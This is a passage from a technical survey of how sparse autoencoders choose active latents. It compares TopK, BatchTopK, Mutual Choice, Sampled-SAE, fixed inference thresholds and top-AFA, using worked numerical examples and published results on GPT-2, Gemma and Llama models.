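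TopK also removes weak activity that a plain ReLU keeps. Gao and colleagues generated simple explanations of latents from short token patterns and measured how much of each latent's activity the explanation predicted. The explanations predicted a share more than 1.5 times as high for TopK as for ReLU autoencoders with similar L0, with only slightly more false predictions. They concluded that TopK latents have fewer spurious activations. TopK can have both effects, because it cuts weak latents on dense tokens and admits them on simple ones.

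### Allocating a limited number of matches

Ayonrinde (2024), in *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders*, describes latent selection as an allocation problem. A batch has B tokens and the dictionary has F latents. A match is a pair of a token and a latent that is active on it. The autoencoder may use at most M matches, and the aim is to choose those that make the reconstruction error smallest. Different rules add different restrictions:

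- **TopK** allows k matches for each token, so M = kB.
- **Feature Choice** sets the number of tokens that each latent can match.
- **Mutual Choice** has no restriction beyond the total M, which makes its selection step the same as BatchTopK's.

Finding the best M matches is hard because the value of each match depends on the other matches chosen. All three rules avoid this problem by assuming that larger pre-activations contribute more to the reconstruction. Ayonrinde calls this assumption the Monotonic Importance Heuristic and argues informally that, because the decoder directions have length one, a latent with a small magnitude cannot change the reconstruction much.

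The argument shows that a small pre-activation guarantees a small gain, but the rule also needs large pre-activations to give large gains, which they don't always do. A latent with a pre-activation of 3 that only repeats what the chosen latents already contribute raises the squared error by 9, while one with a pre-activation of 1 that correctly supplies a missing feature lowers it by 1, yet the heuristic picks the first. Stępień and colleagues raise this redundancy problem.

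Ayonrinde gives two more reasons for doubt. Latents may have different natural scales, so that a value of 2 is high for one and low for another, and a weakly active latent may be critical in a particular context. JumpReLU partly avoids the first problem because its thresholds differ between latents.

In experiments on layer 6 of GPT-2 small, Mutual Choice preserved more of the language model's predictive performance than TopK at the same sparsity. This supports the BatchTopK result on a different layer, although Mutual Choice also added a loss term for rarely active latents, so the selection rule was not the only change. The number of active latents per token had two peaks, as Bussmann and colleagues had found. The lower peak again came from the beginning-of-text marker, but here the marker used about 10 latents, while Ayonrinde notes that an ideal autoencoder would need one.

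Feature Choice starts from a trained Mutual Choice autoencoder and gives each latent a quota of activations. Activation frequencies in OpenAI's public autoencoders roughly follow a Zipf distribution, so Ayonrinde sets the quota of the latent ranked i in proportion to 1/(i + β), with β about 6.8. With equal quotas, the autoencoder recovered more than 10 per cent less of the predictive performance.

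Ayonrinde reports that Feature Choice leaves no latents dead, even with 16 or 34 million of them. The quotas nearly guarantee this. With 3,072 latents, about 25 active per token, and batches of 1,536 tokens, the formula gives the rarest latent a quota of two tokens per batch. That latent is then active on its two highest-scoring tokens, even if the batch contains nothing that it represents. TopK similarly activates more latents than simple tokens need.

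### One price per token or one per batch

Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, compare the rules with Lagrange multipliers, the standard method for minimising a quantity under a constraint. The multiplier works as a price: it is the reduction in squared error that a latent has to provide to be worth a place. If e_t is the squared error on token t and n_t is its number of active latents, TopK corresponds to minimising

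Σ e_t + Σ λ_t (n_t − k),

with a separate price λ_t for every token. BatchTopK, on a batch of n tokens, corresponds to

Σ e_t + λ (Σ n_t − nk),

with one price for the whole batch. (Lubana and colleagues write the TopK constraint with squares, but it also has one multiplier per token.)

The two tokens from the first section show the effect of using one cutoff on error reduction for all tokens. The simple token had strengths 9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, the dense token had 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and the budget was k = 3. With orthogonal directions, activating a latent of strength a lowers the error by a². On the simple token, TopK's third latent lowers the error by 0.3² = 0.09 and a fourth would lower it by 0.04, so the cutoff lies between those values. On the dense token, it lies between 9 and 16.

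Moving a place in the budget from one token to another lowers the total error whenever the latent added removes more error than the latent dropped. Moving one place from the simple token to the dense token raises the simple token's error by 0.09 and lowers the dense token's error by 9. Moving a second place raises the simple token's error by another 0.16 and lowers the dense token's by another 4. No further move helps, so this is the BatchTopK allocation. A single cutoff between 0.16 and 4, applied to the error each latent removes, now separates the kept latents from the dropped ones on both tokens. In BatchTopK the researcher chooses the number of active latents and the cutoff follows from the batch, whereas in JumpReLU training the researcher chooses the cutoff, as the weight of the sparsity penalty, and the number of active latents follows from it.

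How much BatchTopK's shared threshold helps depends on how much the separate thresholds for each token differed under TopK. Lubana and colleagues give one reason to expect systematic differences between tokens. In two language models, they estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position in the text, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. It rose steadily through the text, but TopK gives every token the same number of latents. Lubana and colleagues also prove that when the budget is smaller than this dimension, an autoencoder with low error has to switch between different sets of latents for activations that are close together. BatchTopK can give later tokens more latents, but only if their pre-activations are high enough.

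In one recent test, sharing the activation budget across tokens added very little. Zhuo and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the output of a layer's MLP block (the part of the layer that processes each token separately) from that block's input. In a cross-layer transcoder, a latent can also contribute to the predictions for all later layers. Each version had 360 active latents per token in training.

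| How the budget is shared | Variance unexplained |
|---|---|
| 10 latents in each layer on each token | 27.64% |
| 360 per token, shared across layers | 27.07% |
| 360 per token on average, shared across layers and tokens | 26.98% (in training) |

Sharing the budget across layers lowered the unexplained variance by 0.57 points, and sharing it across tokens as well lowered it by only another 0.09. The figure for sharing across tokens comes from training and the others from held-out data, so even that small gain is uncertain. The gain is probably small because a token that is hard to reconstruct in one layer may be easy in another, so much of the variation averages out over 36 layers. Zhuo and colleagues had also removed almost all first tokens. When they replaced the batch budget with thresholds for use on single inputs, the unexplained variance rose to 29.04 per cent, higher than with a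 fixed 10 latents per layer.

### Longer activations get more places

BatchTopK's shared cut-off compares pre-activations from different tokens, so the length of each activation matters. Length hardly matters under TopK, because making an activation 30 times as long increases all its pre-activations by about the same factor (apart from the encoder's offsets). Their ranking stays the same, and the token still gets k latents.

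Scaling the simple token's activation by 30 raises its latent strengths to 270, 12, 9 and 6. BatchTopK then keeps the six largest values in the batch, 270, 12, 9, 6, 6 and 5, of which four belong to the simple token and two to the dense token. This is the right choice for the total squared error, because errors on the longer activation are now larger too. It is a poor choice if error is measured relative to the size of each activation, because the simple token's fourth latent supplies only 0.05 per cent of that activation's squared length, while the dense token loses latents that supply almost a third of its own.

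Gao and colleagues and Ayonrinde rescale every activation to length one before it enters the autoencoder. This removes the effect and, in the example, restores the original allocation of one place and five. Lubana and colleagues instead divide all activations by the same number so that their typical length is one, and Zhuo and colleagues do the same with a different standard length. That puts different models on a common scale but leaves the differences between tokens. A first token 20 times as long as the rest would still get far more than its share, so filtering out such tokens matters more with BatchTopK than with TopK.

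If feature directions are orthogonal, rescaling each token to length one makes its squared feature strengths add up to one, so a token with more features has weaker ones. With a cut-off of 0.15, a token with 40 equally strong features has strengths of 0.158 and all 40 latents are active, but a token with 50 has strengths of 0.141 and none are. Real strengths are never this even, but the effect generally runs in the same direction, because BatchTopK selects strong pre-activations and, beyond some point, a more complex token has fewer of them.

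How many places a token gets also depends on the other tokens in the batch. In the first section, replacing the simple token with a second dense one took two places from the first dense token. This effect is small in large, mixed batches. Suppose a fixed cut-off activates 32 latents per token on average, with a standard deviation of 15 between tokens. The average over 4,096 independent tokens then has a standard deviation of only about 0.23, so the cut-off that gives exactly 32 hardly changes between batches. Over 16 independent tokens, the standard deviation is almost 4, and it can be larger if the tokens come from one passage, since neighbouring tokens tend to be alike.

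BatchTopK uses a global threshold at inference because someone studying a single prompt doesn't have the large, mixed batches used in training.

Some variation in how many latents a token receives may be useful during training. Ayonrinde found that Mutual Choice autoencoders gave usable reconstructions over a wider range of budgets than TopK autoencoders, and suggested this is because the same token receives different numbers of latents in different batches. Balagansky and colleagues later gave a similar explanation for their BatchTopK results at budgets above the training budget.

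### The "activation lottery"

Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs*, argue that a batch budget turns selection into an "activation lottery", in which rarely active latents with very high magnitudes displace weaker, more frequent latents that may be more informative.

Squared error favours rare, strong latents. Suppose that in 1,000 tokens one latent is active once with strength 10, and another is active 100 times with strength 1. Dropping either one adds 100 to the total squared error, but keeping the first uses one activation from the budget, while keeping the second uses 100. With a cut-off of 2, BatchTopK keeps the first and drops the second, which is efficient for reconstruction. This matters if the frequent latent is more useful for something else, such as detecting a concept.

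Their alternative, Sampled-SAE, adds a filter before the BatchTopK step:

1. Give every latent a score based on its pre-activations across the batch.
2. Keep only the ℓ × k latents with the highest scores as candidates.
3. Apply BatchTopK to the candidates.

At ℓ = 1, only k latents can be active anywhere in the batch. When ℓ is large enough to include the whole dictionary, the method is ordinary BatchTopK.

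Oozeer and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the sixth layer of Pythia-160M with 25 million tokens, a fortieth as many as in the original BatchTopK experiments. They tested the latents with sparse probing, which selects the few latents most closely related to a known concept and trains a simple classifier on them. The table compares BatchTopK with a random pool of latents and with a pool of the latents that have the highest L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squared pre-activations).

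| | BatchTopK | Highest L2 norm, ℓ = 5 | Random, ℓ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance unexplained | 2.5% | 4.7% | 13.8% |
| Probing accuracy, 1 latent | 67.6% | 74.3% | 68.8% |
| 2 latents | 76.2% | 76.1% | 72.1% |
| 5 latents | 80.2% | 85.1% | 78.0% |
| 10 latents | 87.6% | 85.6% | 82.9% |

The filter helped when the classifier used one or five latents, made no difference with two and hurt with ten. It also nearly doubled the unexplained variance, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of reconstruction as comparable. Sampled-SAE reduced absorption, a fault in which a latent for a general concept stays inactive on some examples because a more specific latent covers them. It did not improve automated interpretability scores. Its latents were also less reproducible than BatchTopK's. Between training runs with different random seeds, the best matches between latents had an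 average cosine similarity of 0.18, compared with 0.28 for BatchTopK.

The filter probably does not remove rare spikes. The L2 norm ranks a latent with magnitude 100 on 5 per cent of tokens above one with magnitude 10 on half of them, the reverse of what Oozeer and colleagues write. Over 100 tokens, the squares add up to 5 × 100² = 50,000 for the rare latent and 50 × 10² = 5,000 for the frequent one, so the rare latent enters the pool first.

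They also report two to three times as many latents active on more than a tenth of tokens, and take this as a sign that BatchTopK underuses frequent latents. A small pool produces much of this increase by itself. A batch of n tokens has n × k places, and at ℓ = 5 only 5k latents can fill them, so each candidate is active on an average of a fifth of the batch's tokens. The pool changes between batches, which lowers a latent's long-run frequency, but the increase would appear whether or not rare latents had been taking places from better ones. The gains in probing may come from making the autoencoder reuse a limited set of latents. The random pool did not match those gains, so the choice of latents also matters.

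Oozeer and colleagues designed an experiment with known features that could settle whether BatchTopK misses weak, frequent ones. They built artificial activations from 1,024 features in 256 dimensions, divided into four groups: rare and strong, rare and weak, frequent and strong, and frequent and weak. BatchTopK explained about 99 per cent of the variance. Sampled-SAE did substantially worse, and the team was still looking for the cause when they published. They had not yet measured which features either method recovered. The weak features are a fifth as strong as the strong ones and account for only about 4 per cent of the variance, so the 99 per cent figure is weak evidence about whether BatchTopK gave them latents of their own.

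*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) measured how well autoencoders recover the true features in artificial data with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at a time. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained 67 to 73 per cent of the variance, but their latents matched almost none of the true features. TopK recovered nearly all of them in the paper's "constant" setting. Competition between tokens cannot fully explain the failures, since JumpReLU has no shared budget and failed too. But the result weakens the case that BatchTopK's lower error on GPT-2 and Gemma means better latents. *SynthSAEBench* also found a gap between reconstruction and latent quality, as its Matryoshka autoencoders had the best latents of the designs it compared despite poor reconstruction.

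## Replacing the budget with a fixed threshold at inference

BatchTopK's budget suits only the large, mixed batches used in training. With k = 32, BatchTopK would keep 320 activations for a ten-token prompt, however simple the prompt is, and on a batch of one token it would be the same as TopK. Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the budget with a global threshold after training, and the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues still describes BatchTopK inference this way.

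### From batch cut-offs to one threshold

To estimate the threshold, Bussmann and colleagues run BatchTopK on a number of batches, note the smallest positive value that it keeps in each, and take the average:

θ = average over batches of min{z_ij : z_ij > 0},

where z_ij is the magnitude of latent j on token i. In the invented example below, k = 2 and each batch has two tokens, so BatchTopK keeps four values per batch.

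| Batch | Pre-activations on the two tokens | Smallest value kept | Active at θ = 2.7 | Active at θ = 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, 3, 1.5 and 5, 2, 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 9, 6, 4.5, 3.5, 2.9 and 7, 5, 4, 3.2, 2.8 | 5 | 10 | 8 |
| 3 | 6, 1.4, 0.8 and 4, 1.1, 0.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 |
| L0 per token | | | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The average of 2, 5 and 1.1 is 2.7. At that threshold, 15 latents are active on the six tokens, an average of 2.5 per token, although the budget was 2 per token.

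Alternatively, the threshold can be chosen by counting how many latents it leaves active. With a budget of 2 per token, six tokens can have 12 active latents in total. Across all three batches, the 12th largest pre-activation is 3.2 and the 13th is 3, so any threshold between them gives an average L0 of 2. Balagansky and colleagues set their thresholds so that the average L0 matches the budget.

The averaging rule overshoots here because pre-activations are more crowded at lower values. Lowering the cut-off in batch 2 from 5 to 2.7 adds six latents, while raising it in the other two batches removes only three. If L0 falls by the same percentage for each equal increase in the threshold, the averaging rule gives an L0 of about k(1 + r²/2), where r is the relative standard deviation of L0 between batches at a common threshold. For batches of 4,096 independent tokens, with the spread assumed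 in the previous section, r is about 0.7 per cent and the excess over k is negligible. Even with 16 tokens per batch, the excess is under 1 per cent.

With large, mixed batches the two rules should therefore nearly agree, and a fixed threshold can improve on the batch rule. If the directions in the example are orthogonal, the threshold of 3.1 activates as many latents in total as BatchTopK but has a lower squared error. It recovers four latents in batch 2, which reduces the squared error by 58.7, and drops four in the other batches, which increases it by 16.2. The threshold can do this because, unlike BatchTopK, it doesn't have to activate the same number of latents in every batch.

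L0 can still miss the budget. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several designs with a BatchTopK budget of 20 and estimated the inference threshold from training statistics. Their ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders had an L0 of 19.0 on Pythia-160M and 19.7 on Gemma 2 2B. Their own design, in which a latent's magnitude decays over later tokens, had an L0 of 22.3 and 22.6 on the same two models. It trains on unbroken sequences of 256 tokens, about eight to a batch, so its cut-offs probably vary more between batches, which would raise L0. But this variation would explain the whole excess only if r were close to 50 per cent, so there is probably another cause.

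### How a small threshold error changes L0

The effect of an error in the threshold depends on how many pre-activations lie close to it. If ρ is the average number of pre-activations per token, per unit of value, around the threshold, a small change Δθ alters L0 by about

ΔL0 ≈ −ρ Δθ.

For example, if the threshold is 0.80, L0 is 32 and a typical token has four pre-activations between 0.75 and 0.85, then ρ is 40. Setting the threshold 0.04 too low adds 1.6 latents per token, or 5 per cent of L0. With twelve pre-activations in that interval, the same error adds 4.8 latents, or 15 per cent.

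The GPT-2 paraphrase experiments allow a rough estimate of the density ρ in practice. The top-k gap was below 0.01 for 10 per cent of texts at k = 32 and 54 per cent at k = 128. If pre-activations near the cut-off are scattered at random, these shares imply a ρ of about 11 and 78 respectively. A threshold error of 0.05 would then change L0 by 1.6 per cent at k = 32 and 3 per cent at k = 128. Densities on single tokens may differ, because the experiments encoded averages over whole texts. On Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that the BatchTopK threshold falls as L0 rises, which also moves it towards the range where pre-activations are more crowded.

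Reconstruction error is a poor check on the threshold because the latents that cross it are the weakest active ones. If the latents' directions are orthogonal, losing a latent with magnitude 0.8 adds 0.64 to the squared error, while losing one with magnitude 9 adds 81.

*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) reports errors for both modes. Elimadi trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 12,288 latents and an average of 32 active on two versions of GPT-2 small, one trained to resist adversarial attacks.

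| Language model | Squared error, batch selection | Squared error, fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.1601 | 1.1546 |
| Adversarially trained | 1.1293 | 1.1262 |

The fixed threshold lowered the error by 0.5 and 0.3 per cent, although the comparison is not exact because the first column averages three training runs and the second comes from one. The improvement could come from removing the variation between batch cut-offs, or from a threshold that is slightly too low and lets more latents activate. According to OpenAI's scaling formula for GPT-4 autoencoders, about 4 and 2 per cent more active latents would lower the error by the same amounts. Measuring L0 under the fixed threshold would distinguish the two explanations.

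### Running averages in current libraries

Current software mostly does this conversion automatically. According to Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the SAELens library saves BatchTopK autoencoders, including the Matryoshka version, as JumpReLU autoencoders so that they work on a batch of any size. The Overcomplete library keeps a running threshold during training and switches to it in evaluation mode, according to the Kempner Institute's *Batch TopK SAE* page. Overcomplete's `top_k` setting is the budget for the entire batch, so a user who sets it to 50, intending 50 per token, and trains on batches of 1,000 tokens gets on average one active latent for every twenty tokens.

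Sample code from Stevens, in *Training SAEs*, last updated in November 2025, shows how a running threshold works. It starts at zero, and after each training batch the code applies

θ ← (1 − m)θ + m × (smallest positive value kept in the batch).

The momentum m is the weight of the newest batch in the running average. Once the average has settled, it is about as noisy as a plain average over (2 − m)/m batches, which is 19 batches for m = 0.1 and about 2,000 for m = 0.001. A smaller m gives a steadier estimate but takes longer to move away from zero. With m = 0.001, the threshold reaches only 63 per cent of its final value after 1,000 updates, and an autoencoder saved at that point would activate too many latents. Luo and colleagues use a decay of 0.999, which corresponds to m = 0.001, but they train for 244,140 steps, so the starting value no longer matters by the end of training.

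A running average also includes cut-offs from earlier versions of the encoder. If pre-activations are still growing or shrinking late in training, the threshold lags behind them. Re-estimating the threshold with the final weights avoids this.

Settings do not always transfer between implementations. Overcomplete's default momentum is 0.9, but in Stevens's code that value would give the newest batch 90 per cent of the weight in the threshold estimate. Stevens's code also falls back to a plain ReLU if the threshold is still zero, which leaves every latent with a positive pre-activation active.

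*MetaSAEs* (2026), which counts how often pairs of latents are active together, sets a separate threshold for each latent so that it is active as often as it was under BatchTopK. It sets these thresholds using 5 million tokens. Thresholds for rare latents are hard to set precisely because a latent that is active on one token in 100,000 is active on only about 50 of those tokens.

### Llama Scope: training with TopK and converting afterwards

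An autoencoder trained with an ordinary per-token budget can be converted in the same way. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) released 256 autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, covering four positions in each of its 32 layers, with about 32,000 or 128,000 latents each. They trained the autoencoders with TopK and k = 50, then converted them to JumpReLU.

The decoder directions in these autoencoders can have any length during training, which affects both the ranking and the conversion. The procedure has four steps:

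1. During training, rank each latent by its pre-activation multiplied by the length of its decoder direction, and keep the top 50.
2. After training, rescale the offsets so that the autoencoder accepts raw activations. (In training, He and colleagues multiply the activations by a constant that gives them a standard average length.)
3. Divide each decoder direction by its length, and multiply the latent's encoder weights and offset by the same number.
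4. Find the threshold at which 50 latents are active on average over the training distribution.

The second and third steps leave the reconstruction unchanged, but a single threshold would not work without the third. Suppose one latent has a pre-activation of 2 and a decoder direction of length 3, and another has a pre-activation of 4 and a direction of length 1. In training, TopK ranks them by the products, 6 and 4. A threshold of 3 on the raw pre-activations would drop the first latent and keep the second, even though TopK ranks the first higher. Rescaling makes the pre-activations 6 and 4, matching the values TopK ranked, and gives both directions length 1, so the first latent still contributes a vector of length 6.

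Only the fourth step changes which latents are active. He et al. compared L0 and squared error with and without this step on the 32 smaller residual-stream autoencoders, one per layer, and found almost no difference. Because they chose the threshold to match L0, the similar error is better evidence than the similar L0 that the conversion did little harm.

Balagansky and colleagues found a small loss in a similar test on Gemma-2 2B, with 64 latents active on average. Replacing the budget with a threshold lowered a TopK autoencoder's explained variance from 85.77 to 85.11 per cent, so the unexplained variance grew by about 5 per cent. Their HierarchicalTopK autoencoder, which they trained on every budget up to 128, was practically unaffected.

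With a fixed threshold, BatchTopK's explained variance was 0.13 percentage points higher than when the same autoencoder used exactly 64 latents on every token. Allowing the number of latents to vary at inference therefore added very little, even though it had varied during training. If BatchTopK reconstructs better than TopK, most of the benefit may come from what it learns in training.

Conversion seemed to hurt reconstruction more in the cross-layer transcoders from the previous section, where unexplained variance rose by about two percentage points. Some of that rise may come from comparing training data with held-out data.

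### What changes when latents stop competing

Conversion causes no shrinkage, because a latent that is active both before and after it has the same magnitude.

Replacing the budget with a fixed threshold changes only which latents are active. Strong latents can no longer make another latent inactive merely by outranking it, which He and colleagues give as a reason for converting. However, conversion does not retrain the encoder, so its weights still come from training with competition.

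L0 now varies from token to token, with no fixed minimum or maximum. If every pre-activation on a token is below the threshold, no latent is active and the reconstruction is the decoder's bias. If many pre-activations are above it, the token can activate far more than k latents. In an autoencoder trained with TopK, many of those extra latents may have unreliable values.

Gao and colleagues tested replacing the budget with a fixed threshold in 2024. They ran trained TopK autoencoders with a range of budgets and a range of thresholds, and plotted squared error against L0 for both methods. The two curves coincided only where L0 was below the training budget. Above it, the threshold gave a larger error than a per-token budget with the same average L0.

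The difference probably arises because a threshold allows some tokens more than k latents even when the average is no higher than k. In the example from the first section, a threshold of 1 gives the simple token one active latent and the dense token five, an average of three. TopK training with k = 3 always zeroed the dense token's fourth and fifth latents, so it never corrected their values on that token. At a much higher threshold, few tokens exceed k latents, and nearly all the active values are ones that training used. The problem affects BatchTopK less because its dense tokens already have more than k latents in training.

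OpenAI's other results fit this explanation. The curves also coincided for ReLU autoencoders, which have no rank limit in training, and nearly coincided for Multi-TopK, which trains values beyond the first k.

Llama Scope and the Gemma test both used a threshold that gave the training L0, which is at the edge of the range where OpenAI's curves agree. A negligible or small loss there is compatible with OpenAI's finding, but it does not show that a user can safely lower the threshold of a converted TopK autoencoder to see more latents.

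### Chat, code and long contexts

A fixed threshold gives the intended L0 only on text similar to the text used to set it. On unfamiliar text, both L0 and the reconstruction error can change. TopK's error can also increase on such text, but its L0 cannot exceed k.

Differences in activation length may be one reason the number of active latents changes between kinds of text. If a new kind of text produces activations that are 10 per cent longer, this has about the same effect as lowering a threshold of 0.80 to 0.73. With 40 pre-activations per unit of value near the threshold, that adds about three latents per token. Llama Scope can be affected because it rescales all activations by one constant instead of giving each the same length.

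L0 can also change because the text contains more or fewer features per token, or because the encoder responds to unfamiliar activations with many moderate scores. The average L0 alone does not distinguish these cases.

Few researchers have measured how far L0 drifts. The most direct figures come from He and colleagues, who trained on documents cut to 1,024 tokens and tested on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens. L0 rose from 50 to 55. In the last 1,024 tokens, the squared error was 12 per cent higher than on the training data, so the additional latents did not make up for the harder input. The rise in L0 is consistent with Lubana and colleagues' finding that activations vary in more independent ways later in a text. But the long documents came from a different collection, so length may not be the only cause.

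He and colleagues also ran 64 of the autoencoders on about 4,000 chat histories, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of the model. They found no significant increase in L0 except in the two autoencoders for the final layer. Replacing activations with reconstructions from one of the layer 15 autoencoders raised the prediction loss by 0.090 on chat, compared with 0.162 for the base model on ordinary text at the same L0. They caution that the smaller increase may mean only that chat tasks are less sensitive to such replacements. The test changed both the model and the text, so it does not separate their effects.

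A stable average can also hide differences between kinds of text. Llama Scope's training data includes code from GitHub, but neither test reports code separately. If a tenth of the calibration tokens are code with an L0 of 68 and the rest are prose with an L0 of 48, the average is 50, but someone who studies only code will see 36 per cent more active latents than the stated figure.

Baker and Li show how far L0 can move when pre-activations change, though in their experiment the change came from artificial noise during training. Their JumpReLU autoencoders had a target of 256 active latents and a loss term that pulled L0 towards it. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 203 and 122, and at a lower level it overshot the target by 30 per cent. TopK and BatchTopK kept to their budgets throughout, but a threshold fixed after training has no loss term to correct it.

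A researcher who finds drift can re-estimate the threshold on the new text to restore the average L0, but this makes the two kinds of text harder to compare. If the threshold is 1.0 for prose and 1.2 for code, a latent with a pre-activation of 1.1 is active in prose and inactive in code. To compare how often a latent is active in each, it is safer to use the same threshold for both and report the L0 for each.

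## top-AFA and AdaptiveK: setting the budget from each token

With a global threshold, the number of active latents on a token is the number of pre-activations that exceed the threshold. Two methods from 2025 instead calculate a budget from each activation before choosing latents. top-AFA uses the activation's length, while AdaptiveK uses an estimate of how complex the text is. Both rank latents by pre-activation, as TopK does.

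### Activation length and latent magnitudes

Let u be the activation minus the decoder's offset b. If the latents reconstruct it exactly, u is the sum of z_i d_i over the active latents, and its squared length is

‖u‖² = Σ z_i² + Σ z_i z_j (d_i · d_j),

where the second sum runs over all ordered pairs of different latents. If the decoder directions have length one and are orthogonal, the second sum is zero. The squared length of the activation then equals the sum of the squared magnitudes, so anyone who knows the activation also knows how long the list of magnitudes should be. AFA, short for approximate feature activation, is this estimate.

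A dictionary with more latents than dimensions can only be nearly orthogonal. Suppose that no two directions have an inner product larger than ε in size. The second sum is then at most ε[(Σ z_i)² − Σ z_i²]. With M latents, (Σ z_i)² is at most M Σ z_i², so

|‖u‖² − ‖z‖²| ≤ ε(M − 1)‖z‖².

Solving for ε gives the method's error measure:

ε_LBO = |‖u‖² − ‖z‖²| / ((M − 1)‖z‖²).

LBO stands for lower bound. A dictionary that reconstructs u exactly from these magnitudes must contain at least one pair of directions that overlap by ε_LBO or more. The calculation needs only the activation and the magnitudes, so it can detect a mismatch between them that reconstruction error and L0 would not show.

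Across the layers of existing autoencoders, ε_LBO broadly followed reconstruction error, but the best and worst layers differed between the two measures. In some layers, the distribution of ε_LBO had a long tail or two peaks, so the mismatch was much worse on some tokens than on others. The autoencoders' decoders also often contained directions that overlapped by more than √(20 ln M / D), where M is the number of latents and D is the number of dimensions. A dictionary of that size could satisfy this loose limit, which is about 0.50 for 12,288 latents on GPT-2's 768 dimensions.

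The size of ε_LBO is hard to interpret. Even for a serious mismatch, where ‖z‖² is twice ‖u‖², ε_LBO with 12,288 latents is only 0.00004, whereas two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03. With 32 active latents, counting only those gives a much tighter bound of 0.016. Missing latents also raise ε_LBO, because they make ‖z‖ too short even when the remaining magnitudes are correct.

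### Adding latents until the lengths match

top-AFA turns the length estimate into a selection rule:

1. Set negative pre-activations to zero and multiply each of the others by the length of its decoder direction.
2. Sort the results from largest to smallest, and calculate the length of the first one, the first two, and so on.
3. Keep the number of latents whose combined length is closest to ‖u‖.

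For the two tokens from the first section, the directions are orthogonal and the encoder is exact, so the target lengths are 9.487 for the dense token and 9.016 for the simple one.

| Latents kept | Dense token (6, 5, 4, 3, 2) | Simple token (9, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.000 | 9.000 |
| 2 | 7.810 | 9.009 |
| 3 | 8.775 | 9.014 |
| 4 | 9.274 | 9.016 |
| 5 | 9.487 | – |

top-AFA keeps all five latents on the dense token and all four on the simple one. BatchTopK, which has to spend a limited budget where it reduces the error most, kept only one on the simple token. top-AFA has no limited budget, so it keeps every latent that the full reconstruction needs, however small.

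The rule is very sensitive to errors in large magnitudes. Suppose the encoder gives the simple token's strongest latent a value of 8.91 instead of 9, an error of 1 per cent. The four latents together then have a squared length of 79.68, short of the 81.29 target. If the next pre-activations in the ranking are all 0.1, top-AFA adds 161 of them to make up the difference. If the encoder instead gives the strongest latent a value of 9.02, top-AFA stops after that one latent.

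Training therefore includes an extra loss term, (‖z‖ − ‖u‖)², which pulls the two lengths together. Its recommended weight is 1/32.

### Thousands of active latents on GPT-2

The test of top-AFA used GPT-2 small, with 12,288 latents and more than 80 million training tokens on each of layers 6, 7 and 8. These are some of the results for layer 6:

| Method | Setting | L0 | Normalised squared error |
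|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | k = 32 | 32 | 0.0649 |
| TopK | k = 256 | 256 | 0.0264 |
| TopK | k = 1,024 | 1,023 | 0.000174 |
| BatchTopK | k = 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.000165 |
| top-AFA | loss weight 1/128 | 315 | 0.1321 |
| top-AFA | loss weight 1/64 | 1,110 | 0.0291 |
| top-AFA | loss weight 1/32 | 2,037 | 0.000164 |

top-AFA had the lowest error of the three methods on layers 6 and 8, but not on layer 7. It would be a mistake to read much into this.

 

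Top-AFA's margin on layer 6 was under 1 per cent, and BatchTopK came that close with half as many active latents. On layer 8 the margin was 6 per cent, but that run used a loss weight of 1/24. With the recommended 1/32, top-AFA did worse than TopK or BatchTopK with k = 1,024. All these errors are around 0.02 per cent of the variance, and in this range extra latents no longer reliably help. On layer 6, for example, TopK did slightly worse with 2,048 latents than with 1,024.

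At lower L0, top-AFA did badly. With 315 latents active, its error was twice that of TopK with 32.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that most autoencoders have too low an L0, but even they criticise top-AFA for producing a much higher L0 than researchers usually consider practical. For comparison, the autoencoders in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* average fewer than 170 active latents on each of these three layers. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) suggests dividing L0 by the number of dimensions in the activation. In its benchmark, TopK and BatchTopK stay below 10 per cent, while gated autoencoders have a median of 127 per cent, which the paper says is no longer a meaningful sparse decomposition. top-AFA's 2,037 active latents on layer 6 are 265 per cent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions. Any 768 linearly independent directions can reproduce every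 activation exactly if their coefficients may be negative, so a tiny error with 2,037 latents is little evidence that the latents match features.

A researcher using top-AFA still has to control sparsity, by setting the loss weight instead of k. The weight's effect on L0 is harder to predict than k's. On layer 6, raising the weight from 1/128 to 1/16 raised L0 from 315 to 2,344.

### How overlapping directions break the length identity

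In the earlier example of two features with strengths 5 and 3, if the encoder estimates both correctly, the squared magnitudes add up to 34. If the directions have a cosine of 0.2, the squared length of the activation is 34 + 2 × 5 × 3 × 0.2 = 40. After top-AFA selects both latents, the total is still short of the target, so it adds latents whose features are absent.

With a cosine of −0.2, the squared length is 28, so the target is √28 ≈ 5.29. One latent gives a length of 5 and two give 5.83. Since 5 is closer to the target, top-AFA stops after the first latent and drops a feature of strength 3.

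With many features, the overlaps may partly cancel. *SynthSAEBench* has a realistic scale, with 16,384 artificial features in 768 dimensions and an average of 34 active. If the 34 have equal strengths and random directions, their overlaps typically change the squared length by only about 5 per cent. But if their average cosine is 0.05, the squared length is 1 + 33 × 0.05 = 2.65 times the sum of the squared strengths. Small overlaps can therefore break the identity if they are consistent, as they would be if features that occur together tend to have similar directions.

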